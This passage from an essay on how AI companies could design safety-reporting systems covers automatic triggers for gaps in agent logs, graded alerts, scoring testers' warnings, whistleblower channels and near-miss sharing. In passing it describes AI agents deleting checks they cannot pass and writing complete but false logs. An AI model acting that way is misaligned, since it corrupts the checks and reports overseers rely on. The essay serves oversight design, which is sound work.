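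Hospitals can also check their misses, because a badly hurt patient who didn't get the trauma team still has a medical record. An AI company would have to search for its misses. If its monitoring software lists suspicious signs, investigators could fully examine a random sample of those that nobody reported. In the example, about one in 100 of these signs would point to a real problem if staff had K = 1/20, and four or five would if they had K = 5. Examining 100 signs would take about four people a full year, so most companies would want a smaller sample and would learn less from it.

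A stated rate can turn into a quota. GAIN suggests publishing how much each part of an organization reports, to show that others trust the system, but warns against demanding a certain number of reports a month. A team that has found nothing odd will invent false alarms if it must explain why it has none.

### Letting a rule raise the alarm

The researcher would have no dilemma if she didn't have to choose whether to report the gap. Suppose the company had a rule that any unexplained gap of more than five minutes in an agent's log, or any deleted check, automatically opened a case and blocked the result until somebody had looked at it. If the cause turned out to be a full disk, the false alarm would have come from the rule, which the company could adjust without hurting anyone's reputation.

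The software needs to open the case itself. Nurses with a written list of danger signs still worried about calling the emergency team, because a person had to place the call. If people can change the limits that trigger a call, some will do so to get fewer calls, as the junior doctors in Australia did. A company could prevent this by letting a team suggest changes to its own limits but having someone outside the team decide.

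Automatic rules catch only problems that someone anticipated. New models sometimes misbehave in new ways, and a rule that flags gaps in logs wouldn't catch an agent that wrote a complete but false log. Staff could also become less alert if they assume that anything serious would already have triggered a rule. So a company would still need its staff to report behavior that merely feels wrong.

It helps if staff can report a problem without declaring an emergency. In Toyota's car factories, a worker who notices a problem pulls a cord that calls a team leader. The line stops only if the two of them can't fix the problem before the car reaches the end of that work area. The worker is asking someone to look, and the team leader shares the decision to stop.

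An AI company could similarly separate requests to look at a problem from requests to stop a release. Suppose a colleague spends an hour on each of the 398 reports from staff with K = 1/20, of which 85 are about real problems, and correctly dismisses nine in ten false alarms but wrongly dismisses one in twenty real problems. About 112 reports, 81 of them about real problems, then go on to a full investigation, and five investigators have time for all of them. Without the first look, the investigators found 25 real problems when they chose reports at random and 56 when they started with the strongest evidence. The first looks take ten working weeks in total.

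The real gain depends on how good an hour's check is, and such a check might be worth very little for subtle deception. Staff might also start to ignore "please look" requests. The request needs a named person who must answer it in writing before the release, or it will be no better than an informal question to a colleague. That person's bonus shouldn't depend on the release date.

### Keeping score

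Anyone who reports a concern with a probability attached can be right even if the problem isn't real. If the researcher writes that the problem has a 10% chance of being real, and the cause turns out to be a full disk, she had put the chance of a false alarm at 90%. A proper scoring rule grades these estimates so that people get the best average score by writing down what they believe.

The best-known scoring rule for probability estimates is the Brier score, named after the meteorologist Glenn Brier. A real problem counts as 1 and a harmless cause as 0, and the score is the square of the difference between the outcome and the stated probability. Lower scores are better. A 5% warning that doesn't come true scores 0.05², or 0.0025. A 50% warning in the same case would score 0.25, a hundred times as much, and someone who had said 0% about a problem that turned out to be real would score 1.

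To see why honesty pays, suppose she believes p but writes q. Her average penalty is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

She can't change the first term on the right, and the second is smallest when q equals p. In Ottaviani and Sørensen's models, an advisor who wants to look accurate can't credibly say "probably nothing, but one chance in ten that it's serious." A history of scored predictions would let her say this credibly.

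For rare dangers, though, the Brier score hardly rewards honesty. Someone who believes 5% and writes 0.1% to avoid a fuss increases her average penalty by only about 5%. Under a logarithmic rule, the penalty is minus the natural logarithm of the probability she gave to what happened, and the same understatement increases her average penalty by about three quarters. An honest 5% warning still receives a penalty of only 0.05 if the problem isn't real, compared with 3 if it is.

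The larger difficulty is how long it takes to judge a tester's record. Suppose she gives some warnings a 5% chance of being right, and they are right 5% of the time. There is a 36% chance that her first 20 will all be false alarms, and the chance of an unbroken run of false alarms doesn't fall below 5% until the 59th warning. If she makes four such warnings a year, that takes almost 15 years. Few people stay in one job that long, and the models she first tested would be obsolete by then.

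Companies can build a record of a tester's accuracy faster by using questions that are answered quickly. A tester could predict whether a second run will show the same gap, find out the next day, and make hundreds of such predictions a year. A good record on these doesn't guarantee good judgment about catastrophe, but it would be better evidence than a colleague's memory of one embarrassing week. The company could also score the testing team as a whole, which accumulates cases sooner and doesn't single anyone out.

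Scoring only the testers who speak up would again reward silence, since a silent tester would keep a perfect record. Everyone who reviews a run would have to write down the probability that it shows dangerous behavior, preferably before discussing it, so that reviewers don't drop a worry because their colleagues seem calm. These records would also show who missed a real deception, such as a tester who had put its probability at 0.1%. Company lawyers may object to keeping them because, after an accident, a file showing that one tester had put the danger at 10% could be used against the company in court.

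### What AI companies have tried

By late 2026, AI companies had mostly adopted the simplest of these designs, the anonymous channel. OpenAI and Anthropic each have one, and California's SB 53 requires large developers to provide one. The 2024 "Right to Warn" letter went further and asked for a verifiably anonymous route to the company's board, to regulators and to an independent organization with relevant expertise. In November 2025, the European Commission opened an encrypted channel for anonymous reports of suspected breaches of the AI Act. Anthropic also has an emergency alerting system and a forum for safety suggestions, which together form a rough kind of graded alert.

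AIWI's Third Opinion service comes closer to what an unsure employee needs. It lets insiders put questions to independent experts anonymously and without revealing confidential information. Someone who wonders whether a worry is silly can find out before any colleague hears of it. However, the experts can't see the log, so they can say whether such a gap would be alarming in general but not whether this one is.

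No AI company appears to have announced a deniable survey, an escrow for safety concerns, a target rate for false alarms or a scoring system for its testers' warnings. The table compares how these designs might work for a team of a few dozen specialists who all know each other.

| Design | What it does for the researcher | With a small expert staff |
|---|---|---|
| Anonymous channel | Hides her name from everyone | Weak: few people saw the run, and follow-up is hard |
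| Confidential investigator | Hides her name from managers and colleagues | Better, if routine inspections disguise which ones follow a report |
| Deniable survey | Lets her admit to an unreported concern | Imprecise unless several companies pool their answers |
| Escrow | Gives her company | Weak: there may be no second witness before the release |
| Stated false alarm rate | Makes one mistake unremarkable | Good, though small numbers make the rate hard to check |
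| Automatic trigger | Makes the report for her | Good for known signs, no help with new ones |
| Graded alert | Reduces the cost of a mistake to about an hour | Good, if someone has to answer |
| Probability scoring | Gives her credit for saying "10%" | Slow, except on questions that resolve quickly |

The designs that don't depend on hiding anyone's identity seem to suit such a team best. They are also easy to try, since a company can add a trigger for log gaps or a "please look" button without waiting for a new law.

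Near-miss reporting across companies is further behind. In 2024 the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, urged the UK government to set up a reporting system for AI incidents. In 2025 members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, agreed to share information about threats and vulnerabilities. SB 53 created a state channel that developers must use to report critical safety incidents and that the public can use too. But the law has no equivalent of the FAA's waiver, so a developer that reports its own failure gains little beyond having complied. There doesn't yet seem to be a system like NASA's for AI, through which a tester at one company could confidentially describe a near miss so that testers at other companies would recognize it.

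Such a system would have trouble hiding its sources. Once NASA deletes the airline and flight number from a report, thousands of pilots might have written it. But if a report describes an agent that deleted a check during an overnight repair, people in the industry may guess which company it came from, and people in the company will know which team. Denmark's system offers some reassurance, because it worked with only about 6,000 license holders. It deleted names and also relied on the law to deter leaks. An AI version would probably need both protections, along with a host that has the technical skill to understand the reports and no power to punish the people who send them. It might have to wait until several companies have reported the same pattern, and then publish only the pattern, such as "agents sometimes remove checks they can't pass". The delay would protect the reporters, but another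 company might release a model with the same fault in the meantime.
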